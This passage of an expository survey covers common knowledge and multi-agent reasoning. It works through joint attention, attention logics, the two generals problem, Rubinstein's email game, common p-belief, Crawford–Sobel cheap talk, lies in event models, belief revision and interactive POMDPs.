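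Moll (2011) argues that children first learn about other people's perspectives within joint attention. This makes sense because in joint attention a learner knows what the other person observed, whereas elsewhere it has to infer this and often never finds out whether it was right. Episodes of joint attention can therefore serve as the labelled examples that the learners in the previous sections lacked. A child who has collected enough of them can try the harder cases, where it has to infer what someone else observed.

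Researchers use "joint attention" to mean several things, which makes their results hard to compare. In *A new look at joint attention and common knowledge* (2019), Barbora Siposova and Malinda Carpenter distinguish four levels: monitoring, common, mutual and shared attention, each with its own level of common knowledge. They base the distinction on whether I observe the other person as a "she" or engage with her as a "you".

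In *Attending and knowing together*, Siposova had children aged five to seven play a Stag Hunt, a game in which each player can take a safe option alone or try for something better that needs both players. While the children were deciding, their partner either made communicative eye contact or looked at them without communicating. The communicative look led children to expect cooperation. In a second study, they protested when a partner who had given them that look did not cooperate, as though she had broken a promise. A learner that recorded only the direction of each player's gaze could easily miss the difference, since both kinds of look are directed at the child.

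### Attention in event models

The event model for open joint attention has a single event, whose precondition is that the coin shows heads, and every agent's arrow leads from that event back to itself. One product update removes the tails world for every agent, which makes it common knowledge that the coin shows heads.

That model assumes that everyone is paying attention and takes everyone else to be. Belardinelli and Bolander (2023), in *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents*, drop both assumptions. They add a fact for each agent and each thing it might attend to, such as "Ann is paying attention to whether there is a gorilla". Two principles then fix the arrows:

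- **Attentiveness:** an agent that attends to whether p is true learns whether it is, and learns that it was attending.
- **Inertia:** an agent that does not attend to whether p is true learns nothing about it.

The gorilla comes from an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris. Viewers count basketball passes in a video, and about half fail to notice a person in a gorilla costume walking through the players. In Belardinelli and Bolander's version, Ann watches the video for the first time and doesn't know that Bob has seen it before. Ann believes she is attending to everything. She correctly counts 15 passes, learns nothing about the gorilla, and wrongly believes that Bob has learned nothing about it either.

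In real life, Ann would probably say that there was no gorilla. Belardinelli and Bolander therefore also let agents adopt default values for whatever they failed to attend to. If the default is "no gorilla", Ann goes from having no opinion to falsely believing that there was no gorilla.

These principles imply that joint attention requires common belief that both people are attending, as well as their attention. Suppose Ann and Bob both attend to the gorilla, but Ann thinks that Bob may be looking at his phone. Ann learns about the gorilla and her own attention, but not about Bob's, so she still thinks he may have missed it. If it is common belief beforehand that both are attending, every arrow leads to an event in which the gorilla appears, and the gorilla becomes common belief. A learner therefore can't infer joint attention just from detecting that two people are attentive.

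With n agents and k facts to observe, the 2023 models have (1 + 2ⁿ)ᵏ events, which is 25 for two agents and two facts but more than a million for 20 agents and one fact. In *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)*, Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl (2025) instead put the attention facts into conditions on the arrows. One fact then takes two events in total and three conditional arrows per agent, or 60 arrows for 20 agents. They prove that any equivalent ordinary event model needs at least 2ⁿ events.

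They also let agents attend to anything the language can express, including what others say or attend to. For example, a member of a hiring committee can listen to one candidate on a topic and ignore another candidate. In their main example, an AI system watches Ann read a job applicant's CV to find out whether she is biased. Ann reads about the publications and skips the contributions to diversity, though she believes she is attending to the whole CV. Afterwards the system still considers it possible that she took in any part of it. The logic represents this uncertainty exactly, but the system can only resolve it by learning from something Ann says or does.

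### Robots that can see each other

Attention is simpler for robots that register everything within range. *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) uses this to let a team coordinate without sending messages. It assumes that whether an agent can see another agent or an object depends only on the observer and what it observes, and that every agent knows the rule.

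Suppose three robots are on a grid with a ball at column 3, row 4 and a cup at column 7, row 2. Each robot sees everything within a fixed number of squares, counting a diagonal step as one.

| Robot | Column, row | Range | What it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 3 | A, B, ball |
| B | 4, 2 | 3 | A, B, ball, cup |
| C | 8, 2 | 6 | A, B, C, ball, cup |

A sees B and knows B's range, so A can work out that B sees the ball. B can work out that A sees it too. B also sees the cup, but the cup is five squares from A, which is out of A's range, so B leaves it off the list of what they both see. Both arrive at the same list (A, B and the ball), and each knows that the other has arrived at it.

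C sees everything that A and B see but has no common knowledge with either, because neither of them can see C. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove the general rule. If M_a is the set of things agent a sees, then what is common knowledge in a group G is

I_G = the intersection of all the sets M_a, if every member of G sees every other; otherwise nothing

The chain of "knows that the other knows" thus reduces to checking that everyone can see everyone else and then comparing lists once.

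In their training method, a controller for each pair of agents either chooses a joint action from what the pair commonly knows or lets each agent act on its private view. They first tried it on a game in which two players had to coordinate without always knowing which of two payoff tables was in use. When the table was sometimes common knowledge and sometimes not, the method did better than always acting independently or using only common knowledge. On three battles in the video game StarCraft II, it learned faster than the best earlier method, QMIX, and ended up about as good. It also beat a closely matched method that didn't use common knowledge, which is better evidence that common knowledge helped.

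The calculation fails when sensors are noisy. Suppose each robot overlooks any given thing 5% of the time. For A and B to reach the right list, A must notice B and the ball, and B must notice A and the ball, which happens with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Even then, neither robot can tell that the other's sensors worked, so the list is not common knowledge.

The robots can still act together most of the time. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give both agents the same random number, which each uses to choose an action from its own list of probabilities. Suppose A's noisy view makes it go left with probability 0.6 and B's with probability 0.5. If they chose independently, they would disagree half the time. If each goes left whenever the shared number is below its own probability, they disagree only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, a tenth of the time. In the experiments, performance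 fell gradually as noise increased.

Someone still has to supply the rule for who sees what. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues fix it in advance and mention that agents could learn it during training. The rule also cannot account for a screen between B and the ball, since it depends only on the viewer and the thing viewed.

### Lederman's tree

Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, argues that people lack common knowledge even of what stands in plain view between them, because human eyes are noisy sensors too. Lederman's thesis of the same title gives a version of the argument in which two contestants on a game show can see each other's faces and a young tree that is 70 inches tall. If the tree is taller than 6 inches and both press a button, each wins a million dollars. Anyone who presses alone, or when the tree is too short, pays $10,000.

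Nobody would hesitate to press. But suppose each contestant can judge the height to within 6 inches, and can judge the other's best guess to within 1 inch of their own. Anne's best guess is 70, so she knows that the tree is at least 64 inches tall. For all she knows, Bob's best guess is 69, in which case he knows only that it is at least 63. If his guess is 69, then for all he knows hers is 68, and she knows only that it is at least 62. Every further "knows that" takes off another inch. After n of them, the most that is certain is a height of

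65 − n inches

At the 59th level this reaches 6 inches, so it is not common knowledge that the tree is taller than that.

Each step of the argument involves a difference of only an inch, so nobody has to confuse a 70-inch tree with a 6-inch one. The chain of steps would stop only if people's judgement became perfectly precise at some height. If that height were 7 inches, they would never guess below 7 inches for a tree of 7.00001 inches, which is absurd.

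Lederman concludes that people probably never have common knowledge or anything close to it. Contestants press the button because they have learned from experience that other people do the obvious thing in such situations.

Some philosophers reject the claim about perception and say that Anne can sometimes know that the tree looks exactly the same to Bob, but it seems doubtful that she could know this much about his eyesight. Richmond Thomason treats the argument as a refined form of the sceptical worry that the conditions for knowledge may be missing, and thinks such worries need a philosophical answer rather than a technical one.

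Bozdag and Roy accept that the chain of knowledge fails and return to Lewis's account, which relies on reasons to believe. Anne cannot rule out that the tree is an inch shorter than it looks, but that gives her no reason to believe that it is. Repeating "for all she knows, for all he knows" can therefore bring the possible height down to 6 inches, while at every step in the chain of reasons there is still reason to believe that the tree is taller. On their view, when people look at something together, the things they have Lewis's kind of reasons to believe are public. This seems the best reply, though it preserves something weaker than knowledge.

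The argument is harder to apply to the coin, because no series of small steps leads from heads to tails. A series could perhaps run from a clear view of the coin to a view too dim to tell heads from tails.

For a learner, the number of levels of knowledge that hold matters more than whether the chain is infinite. With the 70-inch tree, 58 levels hold, far more than anyone needs to predict that both contestants will press. With a 13-inch tree and the same margins, Anne knows that the tree is taller than 6 inches but does not know that Bob knows this.

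## Communication over unreliable channels

Agents that cannot look at something together can still tell each other what they have seen. Anne can look at the coin and send a note to Bob in another building. If it is common knowledge that her notes always take exactly an hour, then an hour after she sends this one it is common knowledge that the coin shows heads, just as if they had looked at it together. Few channels are that reliable. Letters get lost, and computer networks drop some messages and delay others. These failures limit what a group can come to know, even if nobody lies.

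### Two generals and a messenger

Halpern and Moses illustrate the difficulty with the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray posed in 1978. Two generals are camped on hills overlooking a valley held by the enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose, so neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They have no prior plan and can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or captured. The problem is to determine how long the generals need to arrange an attack for the next day if the messenger happens to get through every time tonight.

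Two generals who can communicate only through a messenger who may not arrive can never arrange a coordinated attack. General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives, but A doesn't know that. General B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. Now A knows that B has the message, but B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it. If A confirms the confirmation, A is again unsure whether his message arrived.

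An induction on the number of delivered messages shows that no cleverer plan would help. Suppose a plan guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, and that they don't attack if no message gets through. Suppose also that they never attack after k messages are delivered, and consider a night when k + 1 are. The sender of the last message doesn't know whether it arrived, so he does the same thing either way. If he attacks, he would also have attacked had that message been lost. The other general would then have had to attack too, after only k messages, which contradicts the assumption. So neither general attacks after k + 1 messages.

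Halpern and Moses attribute the failure to a lack of common knowledge. Under any plan that works, each general attacks only when the other does, so whenever they attack, both know that they are attacking, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds only one level to this knowledge, so no finite number of messages is enough for them to attack.

A more general theorem covers channels on which messages can always stop arriving, and on which an agent that hears nothing can never rule out that its own messages have stopped arriving too. On such a channel, a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would have been common knowledge at that time had no messages been delivered. This rules out common knowledge that depends on messages getting through, but other common knowledge is still possible. For example, if everyone shares a clock, it becomes common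 knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

### When delivery is certain but the time is not

Suppose now that every message arrives, but nobody can be sure exactly when. In Halpern and Moses's example, robot R2 sends a message to robot D2. The message arrives either at once or exactly one second later, and both robots know this. The message does not include the time it was sent.

Suppose R2 sends D2 a message at noon, and the message takes at most one second to arrive. D2 knows what it contains as soon as it arrives, but R2 can't be sure that D2 knows until one second past noon. For all D2 knows, the message arrived at once, so D2 waits a second after receiving it before concluding that R2 is sure. Since the message may have taken the full second, R2 can't count on D2 having reached that conclusion until two seconds past noon. Every further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes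 another second, so after an hour they have reached 3,600 levels but still don't have common knowledge.

Uncertainty about the delay, rather than its length, prevents common knowledge. If messages always took exactly one second, the content would be common knowledge at one second past noon. The same would happen if the robots shared a clock and R2 wrote "sent at noon" on the message, because the message must have arrived by one second past noon. Reaching common knowledge this way can still take longer than spreading the news. In an example from *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems*, two newspapers receive a secret over channels with known time limits. Both know the secret after three units of time, and after seven each knows that the other knows it, but it becomes common knowledge only after nine.

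A fact must become common knowledge for everyone at the same instant. If a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so it can't be common knowledge for R2 while D2 is still waiting. Halpern and Moses prove that if there is any uncertainty about when each agent starts up and how long each message takes, no fact can become common knowledge unless it already was at the start. Strictly speaking, this applies to people too. When the father tells the muddy children that at least one of them is muddy, they do not all take in his words at exactly the same moment.

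Computers do coordinate, and Halpern and Moses point out that agents can often act as if they had common knowledge without coming to harm. R2 could treat the message as common knowledge when sending it, and D2 when receiving it. R2 would be wrong for at most a second. Databases spread over several sites work much like this. When they record a transaction, the sites disagree briefly until their records match. This is safe as long as nobody has to act on the records before then.

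### The electronic mail game

In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein recast the generals' problem as a game with probabilities, so that they no longer need to be certain before they attack. In a simple version, the enemy is equally likely to be weak or strong, and only Anne finds out which. If Anne and Bob both attack a weak enemy, each gains 1. Anyone who attacks alone, or attacks a strong enemy, loses 2. A general who doesn't attack gains and loses nothing, so an attack is worthwhile only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of success.

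If the enemy is weak, Anne's computer sends a message to Bob's. His computer automatically confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message is lost with probability e = 0.1, so on average nine arrive before one is lost. Anne and Bob can each see how many messages their own computer has sent.

The argument starts with the cases in which nobody would attack:

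1. If the enemy is strong, Anne stays put.
2. If Bob hears nothing, either the enemy is strong (probability 0.5) or it is weak and the first message went missing (0.05). He is therefore 91% sure that the enemy is strong, and stays put.
3. Suppose Anne has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message went missing (0.1) or it arrived and Bob's confirmation went missing (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The probability that her own message was the one to disappear is

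0.1 / (0.1 + 0.09) = 1 / (2 − e) ≈ 0.526

If Anne's message was lost, Bob has heard nothing and does not attack. The chance that he attacks is therefore at most 0.474, which is too low for Anne to attack either.

Now suppose Bob has received one message and no reply to his confirmation. By the same calculation, the probability that his confirmation was lost is 0.526. If it was lost, Anne is in the position just described and will not attack, so Bob does not attack either. The same reasoning applies to Anne after two messages, to Bob after two, and so on, which means they never attack, however many messages arrive.

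A more reliable network would not solve their problem. Even if only one message in a thousand were lost, the sender of an unanswered message would still think it slightly more likely than not that the message had been lost. A smaller penalty for a failed attack would help. With e = 0.1, the argument breaks down at the third step if the penalty is less than 0.9, because a 0.474 chance of success is then enough to justify attacking.

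According to *Faulty Communication*, the result also holds when messages have more realistic timing and when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. It may hold even if the players can choose whether to communicate. Real people behave differently because they seldom carry such an induction to its end. A general who saw twenty confirmations would probably attack, and would be right to if the other general thought the same way.

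### Why one message can be better than many

Agents who can accept some risk need only a weaker condition than common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed common p-belief. An event is common p-belief if each agent gives it a probability of at least p, each gives a probability of at least p to all of them doing so, and so on without end. With p = 1 and no false beliefs, this is common knowledge for practical purposes.

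An endless chain is no easier to check with probabilities, but there is again a fixed-point version. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) describes Monderer and Samet's theorem connecting the two, and extends it to agents who may receive any of uncountably many signals. The fixed-point version uses p-evident events. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened that makes everyone believe the fact with probability at least p.

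Suppose we switch off the automatic replies. Anne's computer then sends just one message if the enemy is weak. Let F be the event that the message arrives. When F happens, Bob is certain of it and Anne believes it with probability 0.9, so F is 0.9-evident. Both also believe that the enemy is weak, Bob because he received the message and Anne because she saw that it was. The enemy's weakness is therefore common 0.9-belief as soon as the message arrives.

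Anne can now attack whenever the enemy is weak, and Bob can attack whenever he gets the message. Anne's expected gain from attacking is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, and Bob is certain to gain 1 when the message arrives. If it doesn't arrive, he stays put, as before. They attack together 90% of the time when the enemy is weak, whereas with automatic replies they never do.

With automatic replies, no event that excludes a strong enemy is p-evident for any p above 0.474. Any such event has a smallest possible number of messages. When exactly that many have been sent, one of the two agents can't tell whether it was that many or one fewer, and thinks one fewer is more likely. The table compares other arrangements.

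| What the computers send if the enemy is weak | Highest p for which weakness becomes common p-belief | How often that happens |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 0.9 | 90% |
| One message and one confirmation | 0.9 | 81% |
| Ten messages, each confirming the last | 0.9 | 35% |
| Confirmations until one goes missing | 0.474 | 90% |
| Three copies of one message, no confirmations | 0.999 | 99.9% |

The last row assumes that the network loses each copy independently. Halpern and Moses remark that the generals could follow a plan in which, if one attacks, the other very probably will too, but they leave the details to the reader. One such plan is to send several copies and ask for no reply.

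Confirmations do harm here because Anne cannot ignore them. If she could commit to attacking whenever the enemy was weak, replies would make no difference to her or to Bob. But once she expects a reply, not getting one is bad news, and she no longer wants to attack. Bob can predict this, so he hesitates even when he has her message.

### Weaker states for late messages

Probabilities are less useful when messages always arrive but at uncertain times. For this case, Halpern and Moses define other weak forms of common knowledge by changing the "everyone knows" clause in the fixed-point definition.

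For ε-common knowledge, the clause becomes "everyone comes to know within the same interval of ε seconds". If we write this as E^ε, then ε-common knowledge of φ is the weakest X that satisfies

X ↔ E^ε(φ ∧ X)

R2 and D2 have ε-common knowledge with ε = 1 as soon as R2 sends the message. This is the right state for actions that must happen within ε seconds of each other, just as common knowledge is for simultaneous actions.

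If messages can be delayed without limit, they can't produce ε-common knowledge for any ε. They can still produce eventual common knowledge, which is defined using "everyone knows at some time or other". This is enough when everyone must eventually take some action, such as adopting the same decision.

Timestamped common knowledge is defined by the clause "everyone knows it when their own clock reads T". If the clocks agree exactly, it is the same as common knowledge at that time. If they may differ by up to ε seconds, it guarantees ε-common knowledge. If each clock is only sure to read T at some point, it guarantees eventual common knowledge. Timestamped common knowledge suits programs that work in numbered rounds, where what matters is what everyone knows by the end of a given round.

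None of these helps the generals, even if they no longer need to attack simultaneously and require only that if one attacks, the other eventually does too. Halpern and Moses prove by a similar induction that no plan can guarantee even this unless neither ever attacks.

The two definitions of common knowledge, the chain and the fixed point, agreed in the earlier models but differ in the generals' problem. If the messenger gets through every time, forever, it is true from the start that everyone will eventually know that A favours attacking, that everyone will eventually know that everyone will eventually know it, and so on for any number of repetitions. But the fixed-point version of eventual common knowledge, the only one of the two that corresponds to what the generals can safely do, never holds.

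A lossy channel can communicate its own failure well. Suppose two robots with synchronised clocks each send "OK" every second as long as they have received every "OK" due so far. If an "OK" is lost, the robot that should have received it notices and stops sending, and the other robot notices a second later. The loss is then ε-common knowledge with ε equal to one second.

### Common knowledge without simultaneity

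Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) argue in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that the usual definition of common knowledge is wrong to require everyone to reach it at the same instant. By that standard, nothing new that people say in a video meeting becomes common knowledge, because the transmission delay varies slightly. A handshake doesn't make a deal common knowledge either, because nerve signals take a short and uncertain time to travel.

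Their definition ties each agent's knowledge to an event that the agent notices. Let s be Anne's sending of a message and r be Bob's receiving it. Write E′φ for "s and r both happen at some time, Anne knows φ when s happens, and Bob knows φ when r happens". Then φ is common knowledge between Anne as she sends and Bob as he receives if

E′φ ∧ E′E′φ ∧ E′E′E′φ ∧ …

When Anne sends the message, she knows that when Bob receives it, he will know that when she sent it, she knew, and so on. This chain doesn't depend on clock time, so it holds even if the message goes by a carrier pigeon that takes between seven and eight hours, provided that the pigeon always arrives. Where knowledge doesn't change over time, the new definition gives the same results as the old one.

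They prove that a message's content becomes common knowledge in this sense exactly when the two events co-occur, meaning that in every possible course of events, either both happen, perhaps at different times, or neither does.

To show what the new definition is good for, they change the generals' situation. Around noon, one general learns whether conditions will be right for an attack at sundown. If so, she sends a messenger, who is sure to arrive but takes between one and two hours. Each general needs at least an hour to prepare, and neither has an accurate clock, though both can recognise noon and sundown. Under the old definition, they have no common knowledge before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. Under the new one, the first general can prepare when she sends the messenger and the second when the messenger arrives, and they attack together.

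This is a real gain, though it depends partly on the sunset, which tells both generals when to attack. The theorem of Halpern and Moses still holds. Two robots that must lift a table at exactly the same instant, with no clock or other signal, still need common knowledge in the original sense. *Timely Common Knowledge* (2013) describes an intermediate case that Ben-Zvi and Moses studied, in which agents must act at precise intervals from one another. The matching form of common knowledge concerns what each agent knows at its own prescribed time.

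Agents in the electronic mail game don't meet the new definition either, because Anne can send a message that Bob never receives, so the two events do not co-occur. Gonczarowski and Moses accept this because the agents in that game also fail to coordinate. They note that if the penalties for a failed attack are finite, one can relax common p-belief in the same way, by tying each agent's belief to its own event.

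### One agent acts, the other sees

Common knowledge can also fail when there are no messages to lose or delay. *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information* (Farestam and Gurov, 2025) gives the example of an alarm clock with two buttons and no display. "Reset" turns the alarm off, and "toggle" switches it between on and off. In the morning, the human doesn't know whether the alarm is on, but knows which buttons they press. An AI assistant can always tell whether the alarm is on, but it can't press the buttons or see which one the human presses.

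Suppose the alarm is off and the human presses "reset". Both agents now know that it is off. The table lists the four things that could have happened, ordered to show what follows from each agent's uncertainty.

| Alarm at first | Button | Alarm now | Who cannot tell this case from the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Reset | Off | Human |
| On | Reset | Off | AI |
| On | Toggle | Off | Human |
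| Off | Toggle | On | – |

The first row is what really happened. The human can't rule out the second row. In the second row, the AI couldn't rule out the third, and in the third, the human couldn't rule out the fourth. The alarm is on only in the fourth row, three steps from the first, so "everyone knows that everyone knows that the alarm is off" is true, but adding another "everyone knows" makes it false.

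After n resets, 2n levels of knowledge hold (2n − 1 if the alarm was on at first) and the next one fails, so the human and the AI never reach common knowledge that the alarm is off, however often the human presses the button. Farestam and Gurov compare this to a lossy channel in which the human's actions are the messages. Information is lost when the alarm goes from on to off, because the AI can't tell which button turned it off.

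They add that if the AI can reason only ten levels deep, five resets are enough to mislead it about what the human knows. This danger seems remote, since few tasks depend on the eleventh level. The example is more useful for showing what to fix. If the AI could openly see which button the human pressed, a single reset would make it common knowledge that the alarm was off. A visible light on the clock would do the same.

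### What a learner can aim for

A learner that joins a group should first find out how reliable the group's channel is, because that determines the strongest form of group knowledge that messages can produce.

| Channel | What a message can bring about | What this is enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Always arrives after exactly the same delay, or within a known limit if messages are dated and clocks agree | Common knowledge | Acting at the same moment |
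| Always arrives, with a delay that varies by up to ε seconds | ε-common knowledge | Acting within ε seconds of each other |
| Always arrives, with no limit on the delay | Eventual common knowledge | Everyone acting sooner or later |
| May not arrive | Common p-belief | Acting together when the likely gain is worth the risk |

The learner needs none of these for much of what it wants. If it asks Bob whether he could see the coin from his chair and receives an honest answer, it knows. If no answer arrives, it can ask again. To predict what Bob will do next, it may also need to know what he thinks Anne saw, and one more answer can settle that. Some tasks need a fixed number of levels. In the muddy children puzzle, k muddy children can work out that they are muddy if k levels hold, but not if only k − 1 do. Exchanging messages can supply any fixed number of levels if enough messages get through.

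Acting together is harder. The learner should send several copies of its message and agree beforehand that silence will not change the plan, rather than trying to confirm everything.

A learner cannot use reports over a lossy channel to make it common knowledge who observes what. Suppose that Bob can see a coin from his chair and reports this to Anne. By the theorem of Halpern and Moses, the fact that he can see it can't become common knowledge this way if it wouldn't have been common knowledge without any messages. The report is itself an event that some agents observe and others may miss. Bob knows that he sent it, but not whether Anne received it. If her reply reaches him, he learns that she did, but she doesn't know whether the reply arrived, and the same problem recurs with every further message. To achieve common knowledge, agents need something other than messages that may go missing,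 such as a shared clock, a convention that they all knew beforehand, or a few minutes in the same room.

Even reliable messages may not be enough for agents to coordinate if they talk only to some of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Michael Chwe in which four people will each join a revolt only if at least three take part in total. Each person knows how willing their neighbours in a network are, and everyone knows the shape of the network. If the network is a square, each person knows that there are three willing people, counting themselves, but does not know that the others know this, so nobody revolts. If three of them form a triangle and the fourth is connected to only one of them, the three have common knowledge of their own willingness, and they revolt. Both networks have four links, so a learner that counted messages without noting who exchanged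 them could not predict which group would act.

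## Agents that conceal, deceive or change as they learn

Messages can be lost even when all agents want to communicate, and some agents do not want to. If Bob benefits when the learner holds certain beliefs, he may choose his words, glances and even movements to encourage those beliefs.

Deception can weaken the test with the cupboards. When the biscuits were in a third cupboard and Bob still went left, where the ball had been, the learner could be 95% sure that he had missed the ball's move. But if Bob saw the move and wants to hide that from the learner, he can go left on purpose and come back for the ball later. If he would do this a fifth of the time, the learner can be only 81% sure that he missed the move. If he would always do it, the figure falls to 50% and the test is useless.

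An agent that watches in secret can do the same. Nobody can tell from Bob's behaviour that he saw the coin in his secret mirror unless what he saw leads him to act differently than he would have in the corridor.

### How much a biased speaker can convey

Reports still carry some information when the speaker's interests are close to the listener's. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much.

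Suppose Bob has inspected his roof and knows the amount of storm damage, t, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The learner can't see the roof and has to decide how much to pay him. It wants to pay exactly t. Bob wants t + b, where b is his bias, and would feel bad about taking much more than that. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the payment and the amount they want. Bob can say anything without penalty, and the learner can't check what he says.

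Bob cannot convey the exact figure. If the learner believed his figures, Bob would add b to them. The learner would foresee this and subtract b, so Bob would add 2b, and so on. Bob can honestly report a range, though, because to exaggerate he would have to claim the next range up, which may get him more than he wants.

With a bias of 0.05, Bob can use three messages. "Slight" means damage up to 0.13, "moderate" means 0.13 to 0.47, and "severe" means damage above 0.47. The learner pays the midpoint of the range, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. If the damage is 0.10, Bob would like to be paid 0.15. "Slight" gets him 0.08 too little and "moderate" gets him 0.15 too much, so he truthfully says "slight".

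Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the general limit in an equivalent version of the model. At the border between two ranges, Bob must be indifferent between the two messages, and this makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. If the shortest of N ranges has length x, their lengths add up to

Nx + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since x must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

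| Bob's bias b | Most messages he can use | Learner's typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing | 0.29 |

Even a small bias can cause much larger errors. When b is 0.01, the learner's typical error is almost six times the bias, even though the learner knows exactly how biased Bob is.

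These are also the best cases. If the learner ignores Bob, he may as well talk at random, and if he talks at random, the learner is right to ignore him. Dean points out that this outcome is always possible. Dean also points out that the words are arbitrary, and Bob could use the names of football teams instead, so a newcomer who hears him say "moderate" has to find out what range he means by it.

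An unreliable channel can improve communication. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) adds to the same model a small chance that a random message replaces the one Bob sent. The learner allows for these errors by shifting its response toward the average, so it pays more after a low report, which is closer to what Bob wants. With a bias of 0.1 and one error in 126 messages, Bob can use three ranges instead of two, though the learner's mean squared error falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Noise can also make some communication possible for biases between 0.25 and 0.5, where a perfect channel conveys nothing.

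### What a lie does to everyone's beliefs

Crawford and Sobel's listener expects to hear a slanted report. Event models can describe what happens when the listener trusts a false one. Suppose Anne has looked at the coin, which shows heads, and Bob and Carol both know that she has looked. She whispers to Bob that it is tails. He believes her, and Carol doesn't notice. This takes three events:

- **Lie:** Anne says "tails" and the coin shows heads. Her arrow leads back to this event, Bob's leads to "truth", and Carol's leads to "skip".
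- **Truth:** Anne says "tails" and the coin shows tails. Anne's and Bob's arrows lead back to this event, and Carol's leads to "skip".
- **Skip:** Nothing happens, and everyone's arrow leads back to this event.

The product update leaves four worlds: (H, lie), (T, truth), (H, skip) and (T, skip). The first is the real one. After the whisper, Bob believes that the coin is tails and that Anne believes so too. Carol has no opinion about the coin and thinks that Bob has none either. Anne is right about the coin and about what Bob and Carol believe.

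Beliefs can split like this without anyone lying. In an example from *Epistemic Learning Programs* (Ardeshir and Ramezanian, 2013), someone shows a green ball to two agents. One is colour-blind and sees it as blue, while the other sees green and knows that the first is colour-blind. The event model is almost the same as for Anne's lie, except that the colour-blind agent has no idea what the other sees, which could be a ball of another colour or even an elephant. Ardeshir and Ramezanian therefore leave out the other agent's arrow at that point instead of listing the possibilities.

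Ardeshir and Ramezanian show how to build event models from simple operations, in which agents learn that one of several things happened, learn different things at the same time, learn something false, or learn what each other is learning. They prove that these operations, together with simple tests of facts, are enough to describe every finite event model in a broad class that includes false beliefs.

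### When Bob lifts the cup

Suppose Bob now looks for himself and sees heads. Product update deletes (T, truth), the only world he considers possible. With no worlds left, he formally believes every statement, including that the coin shows both heads and tails. Deletion can't bring back the possibility he wrongly ruled out when he trusted Anne. He needs belief revision, which lets an agent give up old beliefs.

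In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed rules for how a single agent should revise its beliefs. The agent should accept new information, avoid contradicting itself, and simply add the information to its old beliefs if the two are compatible. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) extends these rules to a single model of several agents' beliefs, then compares three methods. One added rule is that revising one agent's beliefs must not leave another agent's beliefs contradictory.

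When the news contradicts what the agent believed, the first method discards all of the agent's beliefs and starts again from the news alone. It satisfies all the rules for a single revision, but it is drastic. When Bob sees heads, Anne loses her own belief about the coin, although she has learned nothing new.

The second method deletes worlds if the agent considered the news possible. Otherwise it keeps the agent's worlds and edits the facts in them. Bob's one world becomes a world with heads, and the others' beliefs about the coin stay the same. This method also satisfies the rules for a single revision, but it needs extra conditions to satisfy some of the rules for successive revisions.

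The third method always edits possible worlds and never deletes them. Thielscher and Son state that it satisfies every rule, but it appears to break the rule about compatible news. Suppose Bob knows that either the coin is heads and the lamp next door is on, or the coin is tails and the lamp is off. When he sees heads, he should conclude that the lamp is on. The third method changes tails to heads in the second world but leaves the lamp off there, so he still can't tell whether the lamp is on. It seems the method would avoid this problem only if the model also contained a fixed rule that ties the lamp to the coin.

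The rules cover beliefs about the world but not beliefs about beliefs, which Thielscher and Son leave to future work. After the third method's revision, Bob believes that the coin is heads and that Anne believes it is tails, so he mistakes her lie for an honest error. If she had also told him that there was cake in the kitchen, the second and third methods would let him go on believing it. He should instead reconsider everything he believes only on her word, which requires a record of where his beliefs came from.

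Bob would do better if he had treated a lie as unlikely but possible from the start. If he had given a 1% chance to Anne lying and a 0.1% chance to her misreading the coin, he could conclude with 91% confidence that she had lied when he saw heads. Thielscher and Son mention a related approach by Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, whose models rank possibilities by plausibility in advance, without using numbers. With either approach, Bob can consider only possibilities he had already thought of.

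### Models of agents that have models

Bob may also be learning about the learner. His actions then depend on what he expects the learner to do, which depends on what the learner expects of him, and so on. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) develops the interactive POMDP to handle these nested expectations.

An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes one agent's problem when it sees only part of the state. It specifies what actions probably do, what the agent probably observes afterward, and what rewards it gets. An interactive POMDP adds possible models of the other agents to the state. Each model of Bob includes an observation function for him and a rule for how he acts on what he has observed. "Bob can see the coin from his chair" and "Bob can't" belong to different models, and the learner assigns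 each a probability. After every turn, it does three things:

1. It works out what Bob would have done under each model.
2. It gives more weight to the models that make its own latest observation likely.
3. It considers what Bob may have observed, and updates his beliefs within each model.

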